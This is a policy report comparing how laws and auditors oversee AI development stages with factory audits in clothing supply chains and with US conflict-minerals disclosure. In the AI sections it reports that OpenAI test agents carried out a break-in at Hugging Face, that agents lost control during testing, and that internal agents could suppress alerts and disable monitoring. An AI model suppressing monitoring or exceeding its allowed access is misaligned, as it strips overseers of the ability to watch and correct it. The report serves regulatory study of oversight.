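| A penalty on written reasoning | Shortcuts in the finished work, but not why the model stopped mentioning them | The settings of the training run |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Occasional bad answers | The routing logs |
| Damage done by an unreleased prototype | Nothing, because outsiders have no model to test | Logs of internal use |

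Records can help an auditor decide where to look, but a faulty reward or a suspicious document may have had no effect on the model, and only a test can show whether it did. An auditor with both records and tests could use the records to choose which tests to run, for example by testing for flattery after learning that user ratings had become a reward.

Developers don't rely on output testing alone when they examine their own models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to expose bad behaviour, and explains where each falls short. If tests of the finished model were enough, OpenAI would have little reason to do the monitoring as well. The efficiency argument may explain why outsiders rarely look for common faults at their source, but not why they so rarely see evidence that the companies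 find useful.

Some safety questions are also about the development process itself. In its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo Research plans to examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control and whether models attempt this during internal deployment. Even years of testing the released model might not answer either question.

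## What laws and outside auditors examine at each stage

AI companies have sometimes let outsiders read their internal records, but they can refuse unless a law compels them. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, along with a Code of Practice that sets out what its signatories must do. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety law for the most advanced models, and California has a separate law on training data.

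The three state safety laws share much of their wording. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and put most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with amendments that bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to register from 2027 and to hire auditors from 2028.

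### What the laws require

The table shows what a large developer has to disclose, to whom, and whether anyone checks it. The state columns are based on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an unofficial copy of that law; Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, which contains AB 2013; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU column is based mainly on *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by the MIT researchers Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper. A "framework" is a company's own published plan for managing catastrophic risks.

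| Stage | EU: AI Act, Code of Practice and training summary | California: SB 53 and AB 2013 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Public summary in general terms; regulators can request more documents | Public statement of whether and why the developer cleaned its data; no routine check | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Vendors of fine-tuning data | The same public summary; no separate check of vendors | Public statement of data sources or owners, and whether the developer bought or licensed data; no routine check | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
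| Internal deployment | Framework and serious-incident reports to regulators; legal coverage unsettled; no routine check | Public framework; confidential risk summaries and incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services; no independent check | Public framework; confidential summaries and incident reports to the Department of Financial Services; no independent check | Public framework; confidential summaries and incident reports to the state emergency agency; yearly outside audit from 2028 |
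| Inference infrastructure | Updated report to regulators if a change materially affects capabilities; the company judges | New public report if the model is "substantially modified"; the company sets the criteria | As in California | As in California, but an auditor checks compliance from 2028 |
| Public release | Public training summary; detailed risk report to regulators for the most capable models | Public training summary and risk report; no independent check | Public risk report; no independent check | Public risk report; yearly outside audit from 2028 |

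AB 2013 explicitly covers filtering but requires little disclosure. A developer must state whether there was "any cleaning, processing, or other modification" of its datasets, and for what purpose. It could truthfully answer in one sentence that it removed duplicates and harmful material to improve quality. It does not have to disclose how much the filter removed, where it set the threshold or how often the filter was wrong. Nobody has to inspect the filter, and section 3111 itself sets no penalty for a false answer.

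The same law makes some information about data vendors public. Developers must say whether they purchased or licensed datasets, but they can describe either the "sources or owners" of the data, so a company that owns the rubrics it commissioned from Mercor could arguably name only itself. No state law requires disclosure of the error rates of vendors' graders.

Vendors' workers, such as a freelancer who notices that a grader accepts wrong answers, would also get little protection if they reported a problem. Amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from its whistleblower provisions, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of the bill. California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Illinois also leaves other employees' rights under its general whistleblower law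 intact. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

The state laws mostly don't cover faults in serving because they regulate whoever trained the model. A company that sells access to somebody else's open-weight model can therefore compress the weights or add hidden instructions without having to report it under the safety laws. Even a developer serving its own model has to publish a new report only after a substantial modification. Anthropic could reasonably have decided that the routing bug of August 2025 didn't qualify, since the model hadn't changed. The EU Code mentions increased computing power for inference as a reason to update a risk report, which covers changes that make a model more capable but probably not ones that make its answers worse.

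### Which duties begin at release

A company must publish its AB 2013 summary before it makes a system publicly available to Californians. The three state safety laws require a public report before or when a company "deploys" a new frontier model, which they define as making the model available to a third party. Giving a model to an outside evaluator doesn't count as deploying it. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part, so a company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

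Federal policy also concentrates on release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before they go on sale. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has created one in practice, partly because it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models that month. Early access might reveal dangerous abilities in a finished product, but not in a prototype the company never plans to sell, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

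Several state duties apply whether or not a company releases anything. New York requires a large developer to register before it develops a frontier model in the state. All three states require companies to explain in their frameworks how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Large developers also have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California a developer can specify a different "reasonable" schedule, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it.

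These provisions complicate the idea that stages escape scrutiny because they are hard to see. Internal deployment is very hard for outsiders to see, yet legislators in three states wrote rules for it. They have written almost nothing about data filters, which are also hidden. The history of SB 53 suggests why the public will still learn little about internal use. An earlier version would have made companies publish their risk assessments for internal models, but legislators decided that only the state should see them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of the publication requirement among changes made "to address opposition concerns".

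### Three gaps in the rules on internal use

Kwon and Casper examined a proposed federal act and these rules as they stood in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law. They found three weaknesses.

The first weakness is scope. California and New York expect companies to review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. A developer could therefore describe months of daily coding work as research and put off the review. The federal proposal would have let the government demand code, data and weights from developers, but its ban on non-compliant deployment applied only when a model left the developer's custody.

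The rules are also written as if a model stays much the same between assessments. Suppose a company assesses a model, then trains it a little more every day and connects it to more internal tools. If the company reassesses only after a single change that improves performance by 10%, a model that gets 1% better each day for 60 days will end up about 82% better without triggering a reassessment. Comparing each version with the last one assessed would solve this, but the state laws let companies choose their own criteria. The regulator will eventually receive a quarterly summary, but the summary need not include the underlying test results.

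Finally, regulators don't know enough to ask for more information. An official who can demand documents about a model still has to know that it exists, and an internal model has no customers to draw attention to it. New York's register will identify the companies but not their internal models. Incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, and whistleblowers have to recognise a problem and risk their careers.

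Kwon and Casper suggest replacing labels such as "research" with a test of how a company uses a model, for example whether it relies on the model's work or gives the model access to sensitive computers. That would catch the model used for daily coding, but the regulator would still depend on the company's description of that use. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to check, but it could burden a harmless model that runs constantly and miss a dangerous one used for an hour.

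### Whether EU law reaches internal models

The EU AI Act is less explicit about internal deployment than the state laws, but Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act covers most of it. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system for the company's "own use".

One possible objection is that the Act's rules for general-purpose models refer only to placing a model on the market. Apollo responds that developers rarely use a model on its own. They build it into a system with tools and permissions, and one of the Act's explanatory recitals treats a model as placed on the market once it is part of a system in service.

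Apollo recognises that the Act excludes research and testing before any deployment and exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Apollo reads the scientific exemption narrowly, borrowing from EU chemicals law, where scientific research means controlled work on a laboratory scale that isn't aimed at a product. On that reading, a model built to simulate how a fruit fly walks would be exempt, but one that helps to write the next commercial chatbot would not. Apollo still calls the whole matter an open question. The European Commission could choose a broader definition that includes AI research on the scale of a particle collider project.

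Kwon and Casper agree that the Act probably covers most internal use and that the research exemption is narrow, but they cite Apollo's memorandum for this reading, so their agreement adds little independent support. They are more pessimistic about what regulators would learn. Under the Code, a company gives regulators detailed risk reports when it places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators would mainly receive a high-level framework and reports of serious incidents.

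That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the argument about the recital. If building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the company arguably owes the detailed report as well. The Commission or a court would have to settle this, and their decision would determine whether European officials see evidence about internal models or only a description of the company's procedures.

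Even on Apollo's reading, the July tests at OpenAI might not have been subject to the main duties, because the agents were being evaluated and the Act excludes testing before a system enters service. But some OpenAI staff had used the prototype, so lawyers could argue that it was already in service.

### Filings and enforcement so far

The public can read the companies' frameworks, release reports and training-data summaries. It can't get the reports on internal use or individual incidents through records requests, because California, New York and Illinois all exempt them. California's first report of combined incident figures, without company names, is due from January 2027. New York's will follow in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

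Many worrying events may never appear in those reports. The laws recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody steals or alters a model's weights and a person dies or suffers injury;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and a person dies or suffers injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

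A catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Hugging Face break-in apparently injured nobody and caused far less damage than that, so OpenAI probably had to report it only if the deception provision applied. OpenAI had designed the tests to measure hacking, not to provoke deception, which favours reporting. But a lawyer could dispute whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and whether their behaviour showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that California had narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

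The most prominent enforcement case relies on general law. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Officials had opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, after the break-in had become famous.

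The suit also cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This behaviour is much closer to the kind of deception that SB 53 covers. OpenAI may have filed a confidential report about it, but outsiders cannot request one. OpenAI says that every major AI developer has identified the same problem and that the suit appears to single the company out. No court has decided the claims yet.

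The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, profits from the alleged violations, and orders to change OpenAI's practices. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can enforce it, according to McGuireWoods (2025). A $1 million fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. For such companies, an order to stop a dangerous practice could matter far more than the fine.

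Elon Musk's company xAI sued over AB 2013 in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and arguing that training data are valuable because they are not public (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026, finding that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win (Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). xAI appealed, and CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, expected a decision later in 2026 (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*). The group also observed that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply, which weakens xAI's claim that the law threatens the industry. But these companies could comply without revealing much, so we can infer little from their cooperation about how they would respond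 to a law that required filtering thresholds or samples of rejected text.

### What an Illinois auditor could find

Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Outside examiners such as METR and Apollo therefore see only what a company agrees to show them, which sometimes includes raw reasoning and internal logs.

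From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and provide everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of their published documents. The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied with the law, describe any important deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor must also explain in the report the methods used and the nature of the information examined, which would let readers tell whether the auditor had studied logs or only read policies.

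The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It can remove trade secrets and sensitive security information, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. Even the attorney general, who can request the report, may receive a redacted copy. The state could therefore learn that a problem exists without getting the details it needs to judge how serious it is, unless it obtains them in an investigation.

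Auditors also largely check a company against its own promises. SB 315 lists ten subjects that a framework must address but doesn't say how safe a model must be or how often staff must check on it. If OpenAI's framework had promised to monitor all its internal agents, an auditor who compared that promise with the records could have discovered before the break-in that nobody was monitoring the hacking tests. But OpenAI might have complied fully without monitoring those tests if its framework had promised only to monitor coding agents.

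An audit could also cover data filtering. If a developer lists filtering among its defences against biological weapons, an auditor would have a reason to ask for the code, the threshold and a sample of rejected documents. The duty to mitigate risks could also extend the audit to a vendor's data if the company relies on that data to make its model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that promises nothing about its filters or vendors would face fewer questions. Companies may therefore write vaguer frameworks, although New York requires them to describe these matters "in detail".

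SB 315 concerns catastrophic risks, so the audit would mostly leave out ordinary faults, such as a filter that removes harmless writing about gay people or a grader that rewards a broken refund program. An auditor would be more likely to examine a change in serving that made a model stop refusing to help with weapons, provided the company had included those refusals in its framework.

### Evaluators inside the companies

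Annual auditors can reconstruct a decision months later, but an evaluator working on site could question it before staff acted. On 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff decided that a suspicious test could continue, an on-site evaluator with access to the alert could have asked why. Embedded assessments at OpenAI give evaluators some of this access, but only under an agreement with the company.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it is one of three major federal proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also calls for evaluators inside AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). None of these proposals is law, and their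 effect would depend on details such as whether evaluators could publish objections or choose which projects to inspect.

Kwon and Casper note that US nuclear plants already have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data. A reactor stays in one place and its operators know what normal readings look like, whereas an AI company may run thousands of changing experiments. An evaluator would need logs, software for searching them and enough technical knowledge to distinguish a strange result from a dangerous one. OpenAI's own staff saw some of the warnings in May and June, so being present is not enough. But a government evaluator would have less reason than an employee to protect the company's schedule, and could take a concern to someone with the power to stop the work.

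### Cost, leaks and dependence

Legislators added yearly audits to California's bill while amending it. The audits would begin in 2030 to give a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow, according to *SB 53*, a July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Two months later, the bill no longer included the audit requirement. A shortage of qualified people is a reasonable argument for a delay, but firms have little reason to train auditors if nobody has to hire them. Illinois's 2028 deadline creates that demand, though early audits may be expensive or superficial.

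Cost is a weaker objection for the companies covered by SB 315, because each has revenue above $500 million. The penalty for a first missed audit is a more practical problem, because it is capped at $1 million. If a thorough audit costs more than that, a company could save money by skipping it once, although it would risk bad publicity and a higher penalty next time.

Leaks are a more serious concern, since an auditor's notes could help a rival train a model or an attacker find a weakness. SB 315 lets a company require auditors to work on its premises, restrict their note-taking and forbid them to remove or copy material. These precautions protect secrets but could make the audit worse. METR's investigators had so many transcripts to read at OpenAI that they needed AI agents to help. An auditor who couldn't load the records into suitable software might have to judge thousands of them from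 a small sample. A secure computer on the company's premises, with the auditor's own tools installed, would avoid most of this problem.

Auditors may also go easy on a company that pays them. Illinois forbids an auditor and a company to have a financial interest in each other or to agree on payment that depends on the result. But the company still chooses its auditor and can hire another the next year. An auditor with only five or six possible clients would have a strong reason not to become known as difficult. METR's caution about criticising participants in its own assessment shows that a non-profit can feel similar pressure when it needs a company's permission to assess it again.

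The states could make auditors less dependent on the developers they audit by choosing the auditors themselves. New York and Illinois already plan to charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, and a similar charge could fund audits. Developers would still pay, but an auditor who displeased one would not have to worry about losing the next contract.

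## Apparel: what factory lists and audits reveal and miss

For decades, clothing companies have hired outside auditors to inspect their suppliers, and the audited factory sometimes pays for the inspection. Campaigners have also persuaded many brands to name the factories that make their clothes. The industry therefore has long experience of what happens once outsiders know which factories to examine.

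### From the sewing factory to the cotton farm

A brand that orders a cotton shirt usually deals with a factory that cuts the cloth, sews it and adds the buttons. This factory is in tier 1, and higher-numbered tiers are closer to the raw material. The factory gets its cloth from mills and dye-houses, which get their fibre from cotton farms through other firms.

Brands know their tier 1 factories best because they deal with them directly and need to know where to collect the shirts. They may never deal with the dye-house or the farm. Traders and spinning mills also mix cotton from many farms, so tracing a shirt to a field depends on records of every sale in between.

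The campaign group Fashion Revolution checks what 200 of the world's largest fashion brands publish about their suppliers. The table gives the results from its latest report, *What Fuels Fashion?* (Simpliciano, Barry and colleagues, 2025).

| Level | Typical work | Brands publishing a list of suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing (tier 1) | Cutting, sewing and adding trims | 53% |
| Processing | Spinning, weaving, dyeing, printing and laundering | 35% |
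| Raw materials | Producing cotton, hides or rubber | 7% |

The share of brands that publish their tier 1 factories rose quickly, from 35% of 200 brands in 2019, according to Human Rights Watch (2019), to 52% of 250 brands by 2023, according to The Independent. It has barely changed since. The selection of brands changed between these surveys, so small differences mean little.

The fall from 53% to 7% fits the visibility explanation, since even the brands have trouble seeing the farms. But a brand that pays a sewing factory must know where it is, so the 47% of brands without a tier 1 list are mostly withholding information. Lower risk doesn't explain why brands disclose less beyond tier 1. Fewer brands name their dye-houses, laundries and finishing mills than name their sewing factories, although Simpliciano and colleagues describe those sites as hotspots of carbon emissions and danger to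 workers.

Ninety of the 200 brands, including Zara and Walmart, scored zero for traceability. Simpliciano and colleagues stress that 53 of these are publicly listed and blame weak oversight by investors. But listed brands tended to be somewhat more open than privately owned ones. About 39% of the 136 listed brands scored zero, compared with 58% of the privately owned brands.

Even a complete tier 1 list contains little about working conditions. The Transparency Pledge, a minimum standard that unions and human rights groups promote, asks for each factory's name, address, parent company, product type and approximate number of workers. ICAR's *Business Case for Transparency* acknowledges that the pledge does not cover working conditions, ways for workers to complain, or other tiers. A union organiser could use the list to find a factory but would have to go there to learn whether the fire exits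 were locked.

### Orders that went to another factory

A factory list is also misleading if a listed factory sends the work elsewhere. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing 1,129 people. Major brands whose clothes were made there said they had not placed orders with any of its factories. This may have been true. A few months earlier, a fire at another Bangladeshi factory, Tazreen Fashion, had killed more than 100 people, and investigators found clothes there that a large US retailer had ordered from a different, authorised supplier.

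Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2021), in *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?*, measured how often suppliers subcontract orders without authorisation. Their data came from an unnamed company in Asia that places brands' orders with factories and supervises production. The company keeps an authorised list of factories that have passed a building inspection. Suppliers may pass an order to another factory, and the buyer expects them to report it, but in practice they do so only when that factory is on the list.

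After Rana Plaza, one division of the company began recording every order that went to an unauthorised factory. It did not tell suppliers about the records or penalise anyone. Between October 2013 and May 2014 it handled 32,477 orders from 30 buyers, mostly for lesser-known North American brands. The 226 suppliers subcontracted 36.4% of these orders without authorisation.

The company found this out through its existing quality checks. Its staff already inspected each order during production on the brands' behalf, and suppliers told them where the clothes were. The staff had therefore been visiting unauthorised factories that the brands couldn't see before the study began, but nobody had kept a record.

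Most factories either never subcontracted without permission or did so a great deal:

| Factories | Number | Share of all orders | Share of their orders subcontracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never subcontracted without permission | 128 | 35.6% | 0% |
| Sometimes did | 72 | 57.9% | 51.7% |
| Always did | 26 | 6.4% | 100% |

Dropping the 26 worst suppliers would have dealt with fewer than a fifth of the unauthorised orders. The rest came from factories that did some of the work themselves and sent some elsewhere.

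Caro and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of whether a factory would subcontract an order was whether it had subcontracted the previous one. If it had, it was about 31 percentage points more likely to subcontract the next, other things being equal. One possible reason is that an overloaded factory will probably stay overloaded for a while. Another is that managers subcontract similar orders together, such as the same shirt in two colours. Caro and colleagues could not tell from the data which mattered more.

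Price had a smaller effect. When a buyer paid 25% less than the factory's usual price for that kind of garment, the chance of unauthorised subcontracting rose by about 3.3 percentage points, or 9% of the average rate. About one order in eight had a discount that large. Orders for major brands, which made up only 2.2% of the total, were about eight percentage points less likely to be subcontracted without authorisation, perhaps because those brands took more care or because suppliers feared the publicity.

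Unexpectedly, suppliers were more likely to subcontract orders with time to spare than rushed ones, possibly because the less urgent orders were often for plain garments that a small, informal workshop could make.

### Could the brands have known?

To test whether a buyer could have anticipated this, Caro and colleagues fitted simple statistical models to the earlier orders and used them to predict the later ones. They repeated the test with four different cutoffs between earlier and later orders.

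| Information used | Later orders predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None: assume that no supplier will subcontract | 48–62% |
| Details of the order, such as price and deadline | 51–67% |
| Order details and the factory's past rate of subcontracting | 82–85% |
| Order details and what the factory did with its previous order | 92–94% |

The order's details predicted subcontracting hardly better than guessing the same answer for every order, so most of the predictive power came from the factory's history. A brand that had never asked about subcontracting could honestly say it didn't know where a particular shirt came from. But it could easily have learned which suppliers were likely to subcontract by having somebody write down what the quality inspectors already knew.

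For suppliers with no recorded history, a separate model based on their other characteristics was right 63–80% of the time. A brand could use these forecasts to decide which new suppliers to question, but they would be a weak reason to reject one.

The predictions might also become less accurate once a brand acted on them. Suppliers spoke freely because they faced no penalty, and Caro and colleagues warn that they might hide information if buyers used it against them. The study covers one division of one company for eight months, shortly after a disaster that had made subcontracting notorious. It did not measure conditions in the unauthorised factories, some of which may have been safe but never applied for approval.

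### Coached workers and hidden teenagers

An auditor who finds the right factory may still not see how it normally operates. Transparentem, a non-profit that investigates supply chains, interviewed garment workers in India, Malaysia and Myanmar away from their workplaces and without their employers' knowledge. Its *Hidden Harm* (2021) describes what the workers revealed about audits at nearly 20 factories and spinning mills.

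Managers told workers what to say to auditors. At almost every site in India and Myanmar, workers said employers hid adolescents on the premises or told them to stay away on the day of an audit. Some described false dates of birth on identity documents and fake medical records. In Malaysia, recruiters, sometimes without the factory's knowledge, coached migrant workers to lie about the illegal fees they had paid to get their jobs. Some workers had their own reason to cooperate, because they feared losing their jobs if a bad audit led the buyer to cancel its orders.

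These accounts can't show how common deception is across the industry, because Transparentem did not choose its sites at random or ask everyone the same questions, and many interviews did not cover audits. Three manufacturing groups in India and one factory in each of the other two countries denied the findings. But larger studies that Transparentem cites also found signs of deception. Sarosh Kuruvilla of Cornell University examined more than 40,000 factory audits in 12 countries and found that 45% relied on unreliable or falsified information. In a 2018 survey of 203 auditors, 40% said they had met workers who seemed to have been coached.

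Some factories hire consultants to help deceive auditors. They have invented paperwork for teams of workers who don't exist, and taken auditors to a well-run "show factory" instead of the one the auditors meant to inspect. An auditor who trusted the address on a published list could still inspect the wrong building.

### What makes auditors report more problems

Auditors also differ in how much they report. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits by one large auditing firm at almost 6,000 suppliers. It compared audits of the same supplier so that permanent differences between factories would not distort the results. The average audit listed 6.5 violations.

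| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| The team included someone who had audited the supplier before | 4% fewer |
| The team was all women instead of all men | 6% more |
| The team included both women and men instead of only men | 7% more |
| The best-trained member had taken seven more training courses | About one more violation |

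The effect of who pays supports the concern that auditors go easy on whoever hires them, but it is small, at little more than half a violation per audit. Changing who pays would help less than preventing the deception that Transparentem describes, because coached workers can mislead an auditor no matter who pays. Auditors found only 0.2 more violations when visits were unannounced, a difference that could be due to chance.

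Short and colleagues counted only the violations that auditors reported, so they could not tell how many violations every kind of team missed. On average, a supplier's third audit listed 2.2 fewer violations than its first. The factories may have fixed the problems or become better at hiding them.

Audits can miss deadly hazards. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows. Audits in Pakistan still have serious weaknesses, according to *Pakistan wage audits failing to protect garment workers, report says* (Swagath, 2026), which covers a report on underpaid workers whom wage audits had failed to protect.

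Even an accurate audit achieves little if nobody acts on it. *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) used data from more than 1,000 factories that supplied the clothing retailer Gap between 2010 and 2019 to compare factories that narrowly failed an assessment with factories that narrowly passed, which should otherwise have been very similar. A failing grade had almost no effect on whether a factory later improved while Gap relied on cooperation, but it began to have an effect when it put future orders at risk.

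But the threat of penalties also gives a factory more reason to cheat. Caro and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which extra auditing can backfire when suppliers can easily hide violations, because they put their effort into hiding them instead of improving. Penalties therefore work best for violations that are hard to hide.

### The agreement that followed Rana Plaza

Managers can coach seamstresses before an inspection, but many building faults, such as cracked columns, are hard to conceal. After the Rana Plaza collapse, brands and unions set up an inspection system that focused on these dangers.

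The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh began in May 2013 as a five-year contract between clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. More than 200 companies eventually signed. Short and colleagues say many retailers were willing to accept a legally binding agreement, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, because their reputations were under intense pressure.

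Under the Accord, engineers independent of the brands and factories inspected each building and published their findings. The factory had to make repairs by a deadline. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from any that refused to make them. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to arbitration and ask a court to enforce the result. They brought two cases in 2016, and one of the brands settled for $2.3 million.

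Inspectors examined more than 1,600 factories. By 2018 the Accord reported that factories had fixed more than 80% of the hazards found in their first inspections. These fixes were physical changes, such as fire doors and stronger columns, so they are better evidence of improvement than a fall in violations on an auditor's form. But the figure comes from the Accord, and there is no comparable figure for what the same factories would have repaired without the Accord. Bangladesh's government and other buyers were also demanding safer buildings at the time.

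The data from Caro and colleagues contain another hint that the pressure changed behaviour. Suppliers in Bangladesh subcontracted only 0.15% of their orders without authorisation, about six of more than 4,000. Suppliers in China, Cambodia and Vietnam did so with around half of theirs. Bangladeshi suppliers may have become more careful after the disaster, or less willing to tell an inspector where the clothes were. The study has no figures from before the collapse, so it can't show whether the low rate was new.

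The Accord dealt only with fire and building safety, so a factory could pass inspection and still underpay its workers. Its inspectors started from the factories that brands named, so they could miss an undeclared subcontractor. A new council that includes factory owners took over the inspections in Bangladesh in 2020, and a successor agreement, the International Accord, has since expanded to Pakistan. Simpliciano and colleagues want that agreement to explicitly cover dangerous heat in factories.

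*Future of Fashion* (2019), a report by the labour rights group ILRF, treats the Accord as an example of an enforceable agreement with brands and calls company-led social responsibility "fatally flawed". The evidence from Gap suggests that this goes slightly too far, since Gap also got results on its own once it threatened to withdraw orders. But Gap could drop that threat at any time, whereas brands that signed the Accord had given unions a way to enforce their commitments.

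### Publishing names and publishing results

Voluntary factory lists are older than the Accord. American universities first made sportswear companies disclose who produced clothing with college logos, and in 2005 Nike and adidas published the factories for all their products, according to Human Rights Watch. In February 2019 the Fair Labor Association, a group that includes clothing companies, voted to make its member companies publish lists too, and Human Rights Watch called for robust enforcement. None of these steps required brands to pay for safety improvements such as fire doors.

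The best test of whether publication improves conditions comes from Better Work, a programme run by the UN's International Labour Organization and the World Bank Group's International Finance Corporation. Its staff assess factories against labour standards, and in some countries it publishes the results for named factories. Better Work's *Public Disclosure of Supplier Labor Standards* (2025) analysed 5,330 assessments carried out in seven countries between 2015 and 2020.

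Publishing a factory's results improved its compliance with the standards that Better Work disclosed and with other standards as well. The effects were stronger where the media covered violations and where factories had good management systems. Brands' own openness had no significant effect on their suppliers' compliance.

That comparison suggests that what companies publish matters a great deal. A brand's list gives a factory's address, which puts little pressure on its manager, while a public record of unpaid overtime gives journalists and buyers something specific to ask about. But Better Work was already assessing every factory in the study, so the study could not test whether a brand's list might do more for a factory that nobody had inspected.

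Better Work's programme in Cambodia is a rare case in which publication stopped. It stopped publishing factory-level results in 2006 and resumed in 2013, according to a summary from Harvard Business School. *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance* (Ang, Brown and colleagues) found that compliance improved more slowly after publication stopped but did not return to its starting level, even in factories with no buyer that cared about its reputation. Continued inspections may have kept up some of the pressure. In Vietnam, where the programme announced in 2015 that it would name factories that broke certain critical rules, *Public Disclosure in Vietnam* similarly found that staying in the programme had the strongest effect on compliance.

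Brands' lists can still help people who are prepared to visit the factories. In 2026 the Clean Clothes Campaign published a study of Bangladeshi garment factories with environmental certificates. Its researchers used public supplier lists and interviews with workers to find out which brands bought from these factories. They identified Zara and Walmart, among others. Both had scored zero for traceability the year before, so the researchers probably learned of those two from the workers.

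## Conflict minerals: what mandatory disclosure achieved

Clothing brands mostly decide for themselves whether to name their suppliers. The United States made disclosure compulsory for four minerals that have helped finance fighting in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Congress hoped that companies would stop buying from mines that armed groups control or tax, leaving the groups with less money to fight.

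For mandatory disclosure to work, companies had to report more and learn more about their suppliers, and that knowledge had to improve conditions at the mines. These are separate results, though people often merge them. A company can file a report every year without learning where its tin comes from, or find out without changing anything at the mine.

### From the law to a company's filing

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law of July 2010, covers tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold from Congo and the nine countries that border it. Electronics makers use tantalum in capacitors and tin in solder. The Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to write a rule to implement the section. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014. The rule applies to companies that already file reports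 with the SEC, mainly because they sell shares to the public.

*Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, sets out the steps. A company that sells laptops, for example, first checks whether its products need any of the four minerals. Laptops need tin solder, so the rule applies even if another firm assembles them. The company then makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", usually by sending its suppliers a standard questionnaire. It describes the inquiry and the result on a short document called Form SD.

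The company has to carry out due diligence if the answers give it reason to believe that the minerals may come from Congo or a neighbouring country and may not be scrap. It traces who mined and handled the minerals, tries to find out whether the minerals benefited armed groups, and files a longer report. The rule relies on companies' fear of what customers and investors will think, and doesn't itself ban any purchase.

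The courts soon weakened that pressure. The original rule made companies name any products "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In April 2014 a federal appeals court held that forcing companies to say this violated their right to free speech. SEC staff then told companies that they needed an independent audit only if they chose to call a product conflict free. Seven of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023 submitted an audit.

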